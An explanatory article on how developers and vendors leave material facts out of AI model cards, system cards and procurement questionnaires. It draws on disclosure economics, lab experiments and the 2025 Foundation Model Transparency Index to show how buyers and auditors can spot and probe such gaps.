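# Selective omission in AI system documentation and how buyers and auditors can detect it

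## What documents describe an AI system, and what counts as a material omission?

Companies document their AI systems for people who cannot inspect the systems themselves. The developer, which trains the underlying model, publishes reports and summaries when it releases the model. The vendor, which sells a product that uses the model and may be a different company, answers customers' questions in writing. Buyers use these documents to decide whether to purchase a system, and auditors use them to decide what to examine. Both need the documents to be accurate and to include any fact that would change their decisions. Selective omission means leaving out a fact because of what it would show. Every sentence in the document can still be accurate, so checking each one will not reveal the omission.

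### Model cards, system cards and vendor questionnaires

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each trained model they release. Researchers had already shown that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, but such errors were discovered only after companies had deployed the systems. If the systems had any documentation, it contained little about performance. The proposed card has nine sections, covering topics such as the model's version, intended uses, metrics, data, ethical considerations and caveats. Above all, the developer should break down test results by group, by recording equipment and by environment, so that a good average does not hide a bad result for some people.

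The developer writes the model card and posts it with the model. Mitchell and colleagues hoped for a wide readership, including policymakers and people affected by the model. In practice, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) observe in *Model Cards Revisited*, the reader is often another developer on a platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models for others to build into products. The format includes no outside check. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended outside audits as a complement.

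A model is usually one part of a larger product, and the system card began as an attempt to describe the whole product. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype card for the software that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Meta argued that the same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier alone leaves out what happens to users.

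OpenAI and Anthropic now use the term for the long report they publish with a major model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, Microsoft publishes similar material as "Transparency Notes", and Google relies on model cards and separate safety documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, behaviour when the model acts on a computer, alignment, the model's welfare, and general capability. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the same document a "model card", so a document's name doesn't reliably indicate what it contains.

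Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in that report itself, although outside groups such as the evaluator METR also tested the model. The company also corrected its own *System Card* (2026) for the preceding models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing the model's name on figures in three sections two days after publication.

In a vendor questionnaire, the buyer chooses the subjects. The best-known example in American local government is the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a template from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local agencies. It asks vendors what data they used for training and testing, how well the system performs, what biases it has and under what conditions it works poorly. The format is based on an earlier IBM project, according to a footnote in Sacramento County's copy of the *AI FactSheet*. Private organisations also write their own questionnaires. The *Generative AI Vendor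 Questionnaire* (2025), from the American civil liberties group the ACLU, covers security, privacy, copyright, bias and environmental impact. Vendors complete it only if the customer cannot completely turn off the product's generative AI. A product that ships with the feature on but lets the customer remove it is therefore exempt from these questions, though not from the ACLU's general security and privacy reviews.

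The vendor's own staff fill in the GovAI form. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the form in *Disclosure or Marketing?* and interviewed vendor staff, from chief executives to a marketing lead. Some agencies request the form in early conversations, and others build it into formal purchasing. Its readers are procurement officers, IT managers and privacy staff. They may also include competitors, because an earlier version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, opened with a notice that the coalition might make vendors' answers public. Kuehnert and colleagues report that the coalition reviews completed forms mainly for completeness and leaves each agency to judge technical quality and accuracy.

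### How an omission differs from a false statement

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells software that transcribes calls to an emergency line, and a city asks how accurate it is. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, drops or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words the caller spoke. The rate in the vendor's tests was 4% for most callers and 24% for speakers of one dialect, who account for a tenth of the words in the test. The overall rate is therefore 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%.

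If the vendor writes that the error rate across all callers is 6%, the statement is true, but a city official will probably conclude that the software works about equally well for everyone, when it gets almost one word in four wrong for some callers. This is a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Claiming a 6% rate for every group of callers would be false, and the vendor's own test records would contradict it.

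The vendor might also reply, "We measure word error rate separately for each major dialect." This is a technically responsive answer, meaning one that is true and on topic but omits the fact the question was meant to obtain. An attentive official will notice that the reply gives no error rates and ask again, but a hurried one may assume that the results are good because the tests exist, and for that reader the answer is also a half-truth.

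Broadly, an omission is any relevant fact that a document leaves out. Every document has many, and most are harmless. An omission is material if the missing information would probably change a reasonable reader's decision to buy, approve or use the system. Even a blank field on a form can be a material omission. A half-truth, by contrast, requires a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, and courts can treat it differently from silence.

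### The forms an omission takes

The same vendor could leave out the dialect result, or something equally useful, in several ways.

| Form | Invented example | What the city still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blank field | The box for results by dialect is empty. | Any sign of whether a test took place |
| Generic phrase | "We trained the system on diverse, high-quality audio." | Whose voices, recorded where |
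| Metric without a number | "We track word error rate." | The rate |
| Number without a dataset | "Word error rate is 6% in internal testing." | Whether the test used real emergency calls |
| Result for another version | The vendor reports the score of its largest model, but the city would receive a smaller and faster one. | The score of the version on offer |
| Favourable subset | The vendor tested six dialects and reports the best four. | The other two results, and the fact that they exist |
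| Model described, product ignored | The vendor describes the speech model at length but leaves out a filter that deletes uncertain words. | What appears on the dispatcher's screen |

A careful reader can spot an empty box, a stock phrase or a missing figure. Kuehnert and colleagues found examples in completed FactSheets, such as training on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet" and "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". But when a vendor reports only four of six dialects, the reader sees a table with four complete rows and no sign that two are missing.

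Documentation can easily mislead readers unintentionally when it reports results for another version of a system. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same model weights (the numbers that training produces) but have different safeguards, and Anthropic names the configuration it tested in each section of the system card. Without that label, a customer could attribute the restricted product's results to the general-release product. Results also depend on the surrounding product. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat service, the model handled harmful requests better because of the safety instructions the service gives it.

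Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the components around it, such as access controls, stored data and logging. They give the example of an assistant that looks up answers in a company's documents, where the risk often depends more on who may read the document store than on the model that writes the answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance among AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Only four of the 30 widely used agents it examined had published safety evaluations specific to the agent. For the others, a good safety report on the underlying model would not establish how safely the agent behaves once it can send email or make purchases.

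### What a gap can mean

Suppose the city receives the form with the dialect box empty. How it should respond depends on why the box is empty. If the vendor ran the test and withheld the result, the city should insist on seeing it. If the vendor never ran the test, the city should demand one. If the answer exists but the vendor doesn't know it, perhaps because another company trained the speech model, the city should approach the developer. If the question doesn't apply, for example because the product handles only typed messages, the city can move on. The city can't tell from the empty box which case applies unless it has required the vendor to mark the reason.

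The third possibility is common. Many vendors build on models from companies such as OpenAI, and several told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not share details of the original training data, even if they were willing to, because they had no access to them.

Outsiders can only partly determine why information is missing. In the Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" where they had confirmed that something did not exist, "Not applicable" where a field was irrelevant to the agent, and "None found" where they had located no public information. In the last case, the company may still have done the work. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

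Calling an omission selective implies a motive as well as an absence. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longer than AI researchers have. In *Outcome reporting bias in trials*, Kirkham, Altman and colleagues (2018) use a definition that requires both that the researchers recorded the outcome and that they chose what to publish based on the results. A published report seldom contains direct evidence that the results drove that choice, and it may contain no evidence that the outcome was recorded.

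Their classification system, ORBIT, therefore separates outcomes that a trial clearly measured, outcomes that it clearly did not measure, and outcomes whose status is unclear. If a report does not mention an outcome, reviewers use clinical judgement to rate the risk of bias. The risk is high if the researchers probably measured the outcome and left it out because the result was not statistically significant, and low if they probably never measured it.

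This judgement depends on knowing how trials work. In a review of an epilepsy drug, nearly all the trials reported how many patients had their seizure frequency reduced by at least half, but only six fully reported how many had no seizures at all. A team that counted seizures to measure the reduction must also have known which patients had none. Kirkham and colleagues report that such reasoning detects bias with high sensitivity even without the trial protocols, though it still yields a degree of suspicion rather than proof.

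The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which compares documentation from five leading developers, describes major differences in scope, depth and structure. There is no settled list of tests that every developer runs, so it is harder for an expert to infer that a missing result probably exists. The inference can still work when the missing result would have been easy to produce. For example, a transcription vendor that reports an average over calls labelled by dialect could have computed the rate for each dialect in minutes.

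Proving that a company withheld a result also doesn't prove that it did wrong. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might withhold proprietary training methods, and warned that reporting results by group must not compromise people's privacy. Meta pointed out that a precise description of a system could help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a workable approach to security, in which developers publish the design, evaluation methods and general hazards but share the exact attack prompts and filter thresholds only through trusted channels. They are less accepting of trade secrecy, and argue that companies classify far too much ordinary training data as intellectual property.

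Most of these reasons justify withholding a detail, but not concealing that it exists. A vendor can state that outside testers broke through its safeguards, and how often, while keeping the successful prompts private. Even when training data are confidential, Mitchell and colleagues ask for basic figures on the groups represented in them.

### Why materiality depends on use

The 24% error rate would alarm a city that runs an emergency line, because a dispatcher who reads the wrong street name may send an ambulance to the wrong place. The average error rate hides which callers face this risk. The 24% rate matters much less when programmers use the same speech model to dictate requests to a code assistant, because they can see a garbled request on the screen and retype it. Few buyers of the code assistant would change their decision on learning the rate, although an employer buying it for a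 programmer who cannot type might.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the operator of a surveillance system may care most about the people it fails to detect, while the people under surveillance may care most about false alarms. A document that includes only one of these error rates can be adequate for one reader and materially incomplete for the other.

A buyer has to judge whether a missing fact is material before knowing what it is. One practical method is to consider its plausible values. If the city would buy the transcriber with a dialect error rate of 4% but not 24%, it needs the figure before it signs. If it would buy at either rate, it can get the figure later. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every future customer, which limits what anyone can fairly expect of a model card. A vendor answering a particular city's questionnaire knows that the product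 will transcribe emergency calls, so it has much less excuse for treating the dialect error rate as a minor detail.

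## Why do sellers leave things out, and why do readers miss it?

The transcription vendor that reports a 6% error rate leaves out the 24% rate for one dialect because it could lose the contract by disclosing it. Yet economists who study disclosure first predicted that such omissions would not work. If sellers cannot lie, and buyers think carefully about why a seller has said nothing, all but the worst sellers will reveal what they know. This result, called unravelling, depends on strict conditions, and AI purchasing meets only some of them.

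### Why silence should give a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the buyer knows that the seller knows how many. The seller may say nothing or something vague, such as "at least six", but may not lie. Grossman reasoned that the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar conclusion about a salesman who withholds facts about a product.

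Suppose product quality has five equally common levels, from 1 to 5, every seller can prove its level for free, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. At first, buyers assume that a product is of average quality if its seller doesn't disclose the level.

| What buyers pay a silent seller | Who earns more by disclosing | Who remains silent |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the average of all five levels | Levels 4 and 5 | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
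| 2, the average of levels 1 to 3 | Level 3 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| 1.5, the average of levels 1 and 2 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| 1 | Nobody | Level 1 |

Each time the better sellers disclose their quality, the average quality of the silent sellers falls, and the best of those still silent now lose money by not disclosing. In the end only the worst seller has no reason to disclose, so buyers know that a silent seller is the worst. If this is right, a law against lying is enough, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing.

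Grossman limited the argument to facts that are easy to state and that a third party could check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A promise that the product will "make the buyer happy" doesn't qualify. Many statements in AI documents, such as a claim to have trained on "diverse, high-quality audio", are closer to that kind of promise.

### What happened when people played the game

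*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on the five-level case. The 2018 revision of the working paper describes the main sessions, in which 324 people, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds at Harvard Business School. In each round the software paired people anonymously and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip, but could not lie or be vague, because the software passed on only the true number.

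The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number in steps of one half. Receivers earned more when their guess was closer to the number, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. Everyone knew the rules, so a receiver who saw a blank message knew that the sender had chosen to withhold the number.

Some participants kept one role throughout, while others switched roles at random. After every round, one group learned the true number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings.

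| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, random roles | Feedback, random roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average true number after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
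| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average overestimate | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Unravelling began as Grossman and Milgrom would expect but stopped partway. Senders with a 4 or 5 nearly always reported it, but without feedback, more than half of those with a 2 stayed silent. They had little reason to report it, because receivers in the fixed-role sessions guessed 2.24 on average after silence and 2.20 after a sender reported a 2. Senders seem to have understood this, since they estimated the average guess after silence at 2.27.

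Receivers understood senders less well. In the same sessions, they believed senders reported a 2 about 27% of the time, but senders actually did so 42% of the time. They therefore overestimated how often a silent sender was hiding a middling number. Switching roles didn't correct this error, even though the same people withheld low numbers when they were senders. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten in an extra task, receivers still lost about the same share of their possible earnings.

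Feedback helped receivers guess more accurately. Over the first 15 rounds, receivers who got it guessed an average of 2.19 after silence, when the true average was 1.90. Over the last 15, they guessed 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. Senders responded, and in the final five rounds they reported two-thirds of their 2s and every 3. In the fixed-role sessions without feedback, receivers overestimated by 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and 0.59 in the last 15.

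General information was a poor substitute. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed the participants who had switched roles how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, but these participants' guesses did not change significantly over the next five rounds. In an earlier account on the economics site VoxEU, the same researchers had called this kind of summary effective, but the data in the revised paper don't support that. A procurement office that only warns its staff that vendors withhold bad results may therefore achieve little.

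Procurement officers may be warier than students guessing numbers. But sellers can profit from silence wherever readers infer too little from it. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* makes the same argument about share markets. If prices don't fully reflect what a company's silence implies, the company is under less pressure to disclose, and discloses less.

### How sellers with bad results hide among sellers with none

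The receivers in the experiment knew that the sender had a number. A city that sees an empty box for dialect results doesn't know whether the vendor has any results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without changing the company's future earnings. His explanation was that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has the information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* applies the same logic to sellers. Because some silent sellers have nothing to disclose, buyers would be wrong to assume the worst of all of them, so sellers with bad results can pass as sellers with none.

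An example shows how much this helps sellers hide poor results. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a share p of sellers have tested their product and know its quality. The others don't know, and can't prove that they don't. Buyers again pay what they expect a product to be worth, and they pay a price t when the seller discloses no result. A tested seller will therefore disclose a result above t and withhold one below it.

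The silent group then has two parts. Untested sellers make up a share 1 − p of the market, and their average quality is 1/2. Tested sellers with results below t make up a share pt, and their average quality is t/2. Buyers who reason correctly pay the average for the whole silent group:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t]

Multiplying out gives p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, whose positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). If half the sellers have tested, t is about 0.41, so 41% of tested sellers stay silent. If 90% have tested, t is about 0.24. The threshold reaches zero, as in full unravelling, only when buyers know that every seller has tested.

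Buyers in this example know that some silent sellers are hiding bad results, but they cannot tell which ones, so they pay all silent sellers the same price, which is right on average. With half the sellers tested, those hiding a bad result have an average quality of 0.21 and receive 0.41. Untested sellers have an average quality of 0.5 but also receive 0.41, because the sellers hiding bad results lower the price for everyone who is silent.

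A missing test result is more suspicious when most sellers run the test. When half the sellers have tested, 29% of the silent ones are hiding a result, and when 90% have tested, 68% are. A missing score on a benchmark that nearly every large developer runs is therefore much more suspicious than a small vendor's missing results for one dialect. Some vendors really don't know how another company trained the model they use, which makes it easier for other vendors to pretend they don't know.

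According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in models of this kind is that unravelling fails when the seller cannot prove that it lacks evidence. A buyer can partly fix this by requiring an answer status for each question: tested and reported, tested and withheld, not tested, not known, or not applicable. If sellers label their answers truthfully, buyers can distinguish sellers who did not test from those who withheld results. Untested sellers receive 0.5. Unravelling resumes among the sellers who tested, until the price for those who withhold results reaches zero.

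Making sellers say whether they tested therefore makes it much harder to pass off a withheld result as a test that was never run, even if they reveal no results. A seller could still falsely write "not tested", but unlike leaving the box empty, that would be a lie, and the seller's own records could expose it. Readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from the label. The receivers in the Harvard experiment were in the same position as a buyer who reads "tested and withheld", and without feedback they guessed about half a level too high.

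### Why a seller may prefer not to test

The label also gives sellers more reason not to test. In the example with half the sellers tested, an untested seller receives 0.41 when it says nothing and 0.5 when it can credibly say that it has not tested. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes the underlying paradox that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

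The same numbers show how this can happen. Where disclosure is voluntary and buyers cannot see who has tested, a seller that tests can publish a good result, or stay silent after a bad one and still receive 0.414, the same as an untested seller. Tested sellers receive 0.586 on average, so a test is worth running if it costs less than about 0.17. The incentive to test grows as more sellers test, because buyers then pay silent sellers less. When 90% of sellers have tested, a test is worth about 0.29.

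If the law requires every seller to publish any result it has, a tested seller receives whatever its test showed, which averages 0.5. An untested seller also receives 0.5, without paying for a test, so no seller gains by testing if testing costs anything.

AI developers also test to improve their models, so they can't stay ignorant of everything. Strategic ignorance is more plausible for narrow tests that help little in development and are likely to produce bad results. For example, a transcription vendor that had to disclose any error rate it measured by dialect could leave its test recordings unlabelled by dialect, so that it had no such rate to disclose. A buyer who accepts "not tested" without consequence rewards this. The buyer can instead require the test before signing, run it independently, or treat an untested product as worse than average.

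Sellers can also choose an uninformative test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) analysed sellers who decide what information to generate, and concluded that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such markets. A buyer learns from such a certificate that a product passed, but not by how much.

### When disclosure is costly

Unravelling also rests on the assumption that disclosure is free. If proving quality costs the seller 0.6 of a level in the five-level example, levels 3, 4 and 5 still disclose. A seller at level 2 would keep only 1.4 by disclosing, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent alongside level 1, so unravelling stops there. At a cost of 1.2, level 3 stays silent too. In practice, preparing evidence for outsiders can be expensive, and vendors give other reasons for silence, including trade secrecy.

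When disclosure has a fixed cost, silence still suggests bad news, but not necessarily the worst. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds this pattern in a model where a manager tells investors only sufficiently good news, either because disclosure is costly or because investors are unsure whether the manager has any information.

A reader who takes silence as a sign of a weak or harmless model could be badly wrong if disclosure hurts developers of better models more. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from that, so whenever a warning carries a chance of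 provoking the rival, advanced laboratories withhold their findings more often than less advanced ones.

Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding concedes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, so the mechanism remains theoretical. It is also weaker in a private sale, where the buyer can promise confidentiality, so it affects public system cards more than answers to a questionnaire.

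Competition can lead sellers of good products to withhold information even when disclosure costs nothing. The economist Hotz describes markets in which products have several attributes and customers want different things. Better information can make those customers more sensitive to price, and the resulting price competition lowers every firm's profits. A vendor with a good product might then prefer that nobody could compare its results with a competitor's.

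### Which assumptions fit AI purchasing

The ban on lying fits AI vendors fairly well, because a vendor that invents a test result takes a legal risk. But the senders in the Harvard experiment had to report an exact number or nothing, while a vendor can write "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Grossman's ideal buyer would assume the least flattering test consistent with those words, but few people who fill in a scoring sheet read that way.

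Using an AI system is a poor way for buyers to discover what its seller left out. Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work best for features that buyers can judge quickly and repeatedly, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, and less well for infrequent purchases, such as houses and cars. A city may buy emergency transcription software only once in several years. If the software garbles a street name, the dispatcher may blame the caller or the phone line, and nobody may connect the error with a box the seller left empty on a form.

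Even prompt feedback about outcomes may not make up for missing information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, had 330 people make 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and suspicious hotel reviews. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, three, six or nine of which were low-quality. After each decision, they learned whether it was correct. Participants who had no information about the systems overestimated the number of low-quality ones when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not significantly improve.

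No seller chose what to reveal in that study, so it is not evidence about how people interpret a seller's silence. But it does suggest why the Harvard feedback was unusually helpful. Jin and colleagues told receivers the number the sender had hidden, while Erlei and colleagues told participants only whether one decision had turned out right. The second kind of feedback is closer to what a buyer of AI learns in practice. Partial information could still help. When participants could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its training data, they earned significantly more in markets with three or six bad systems, but the gain was not significant with nine.

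The five-level example also assumes that quality is a single scale, but an AI product has many properties, including accuracy, security, privacy and cost. In the experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one. The receivers did not become more suspicious. A vendor that learned this could publish a strong accuracy score, say nothing about security, and lose little.

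A seller with several results on the same subject can also choose which ones to show. If six independent scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected average is 0.5 for all six but 0.64 for the best four. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which senders select true evidence from a larger pool, and distinguishes the effects of this selection from those of concealment. A buyer who sees four good dialect results may not realize that the seller left others out.

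Buyers may also miss an omission because they don't know the problem exists. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a single seller whose customers are not all aware that the product could have a harmful effect. The larger the unaware share, the less likely the seller is to disclose. A city that has never heard of dialect differences in speech recognition won't be suspicious of a document that doesn't mention them, and a vendor that raised the subject would only give the city a new concern.

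Buyers have one advantage over the people in these experiments because they can ask about missing information. A receiver at Harvard who saw a blank message could only guess, but a city can ask the vendor whether it ran the test and decline to score the bid until the vendor answers.

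## What do model cards and system cards leave out?

A buyer can question a vendor, but most readers of a model card or system card have only what the developer chose to publish. Researchers measure what is missing by listing facts a reader might need and looking for each one. The best-known list covers foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items. Scores averaged 41 and ranged from 14 to 95.

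None of the 13 adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the test.

### How the Index works

The Index first appeared in 2023, and this is its third edition. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators on which it publishes enough information. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, its test results and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. If another firm holds a fact, the developer can still earn the point by saying so and naming that firm.

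Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to write a report addressing every indicator for their main model as of May 2025, and seven did. The share submitting reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to the project's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers wrote reports for six more companies, using websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. One company that declined said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

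Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond.

| Company and model | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
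| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | Researchers |

The paper gives Anthropic and Meta two different scores each, and the table uses the combination that reproduces the published average of 40.69. Most of these companies have since released new models, so the scores describe their documentation in 2025.

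### The weakest topics

Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact. Eight of the 13 disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subject matter of their training data. Only IBM named the sources of data it had licensed, although news organisations have widely reported such deals at other companies. Nine companies said whose computers they trained on, but only IBM and Writer said how much computing the final training run took. No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its model. By contrast, companies averaged 69% for their rules on acceptable use, which all of them publish in some form.

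Many of these facts would not change a particular buyer's decision. A city choosing transcription software for its emergency line will rarely care how much water the developer used in training. It will care about tests, and developers report good test results differently from bad ones.

| Number of the 13 companies that publish | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards added in training |
|---|---|---|---|
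| A list of those they considered or built in | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

More companies publish capability results than list the capabilities they trained for. The reverse is true of risks. Nine companies list the risks they considered, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because capability scores help sell a model, while risk scores could help someone sue the company. A list of risks without results can still reassure a hurried reader, who may assume that a company that names a risk has also measured it.

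### Why the average fell by 17 points

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest figure, but most of the fall comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored.

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Index. They averaged 49 in 2025, and the changes that Wan and colleagues report for each company imply an average of about 55 in 2024. That decline accounts for five or six points of the 17-point drop in the overall average. About three more points were lost because the companies that left after 2024 had scored higher than the nine that stayed. The remaining eight came from the addition of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

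The indicators changed too, and only nine of the 100 are the same as in 2024. The researchers derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 from scratch, and several of the revised indicators are stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The fall of five or six points therefore partly reflects stricter scoring, and separating that from any real drop in disclosure would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 list. The nine companies' scores also moved in different directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

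Facts that a company has stopped publishing are better evidence, because they don't depend on the scoring. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), along with the computing power and energy it had used. It disclosed none of these for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems caught people misusing the model, and what warnings and bans followed. The o3 card included little on this subject beyond a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image if the request may break the rules.

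These cases rule out some innocent explanations. AI21 Labs had already counted and published the size of its training data, and it could hardly have trained the next model without knowing how much data it used. The motive is still unclear, because the two sets of documents describe different models, and a figure that was harmless to publish in 2024 might have been more useful to competitors in 2025. Not every lapse matters to buyers, few of whom would choose a model by its developer's cloud provider. Mistral lost a point because its 2025 model was not available for download, which is a change in the product rather than an omission.

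### How much of the gap is concealment?

A missing point could mean that the company hid something, that nobody there had written the fact down, or that the researchers overlooked it.

Someone who looks through a developer's website only once is likely to miss some public information. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues searched for information themselves and also ran an AI agent. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on eight. They combined the two searches before scoring.

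A company's score also depends heavily on the effort it puts in. After seeing their initial scores, the 13 companies on average clarified, corrected or updated their entries on 19 indicators and gained almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Much of the missing information was evidently not secret, because the companies supplied it when asked precise questions. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those that left the researchers to write them averaged 25.

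Companies that agree to write a report may have been more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable model weights, where writing a report should make no difference. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group does seem somewhat more open, but its score was only about a third higher on these indicators, compared with more than double on the full list. This is a rough check, with 13 companies and six indicators, but it suggests that a good part of the difference on the full list comes from writing the report.

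IBM's score of 95 is the best evidence that the other companies could have published more. IBM earned every point for data, computing and cost, and six points that no other company earned. It disclosed that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build. Writer earned every point for computing power without releasing its model's weights, so companies can disclose this information about closed models too. Eight companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, which weakens security as an excuse for withholding information. They include Google and Anthropic, which had cited security or secrecy elsewhere.

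But IBM's example doesn't show that disclosure would be equally easy for everyone. Outside estimates suggest that developers say least about computing power for the models that used the most of it, and those developers may have more to lose if a competitor learns the figure. Copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to keep quiet about their training data. Some companies admit that they withhold information. Anthropic's entries describe the information as proprietary for 27 indicators, Amazon's acknowledge that it does not disclose 33, and Google's do the same for 30, sometimes with a specific reason. This is better than a blank because the reader knows that the company considered the question, but a company that declines to disclose a test result still hasn't said whether it ran the test.

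The kind of customer also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the groups are small and Amazon, with 39 points, is well below the other three business sellers.

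### Agents built on the models

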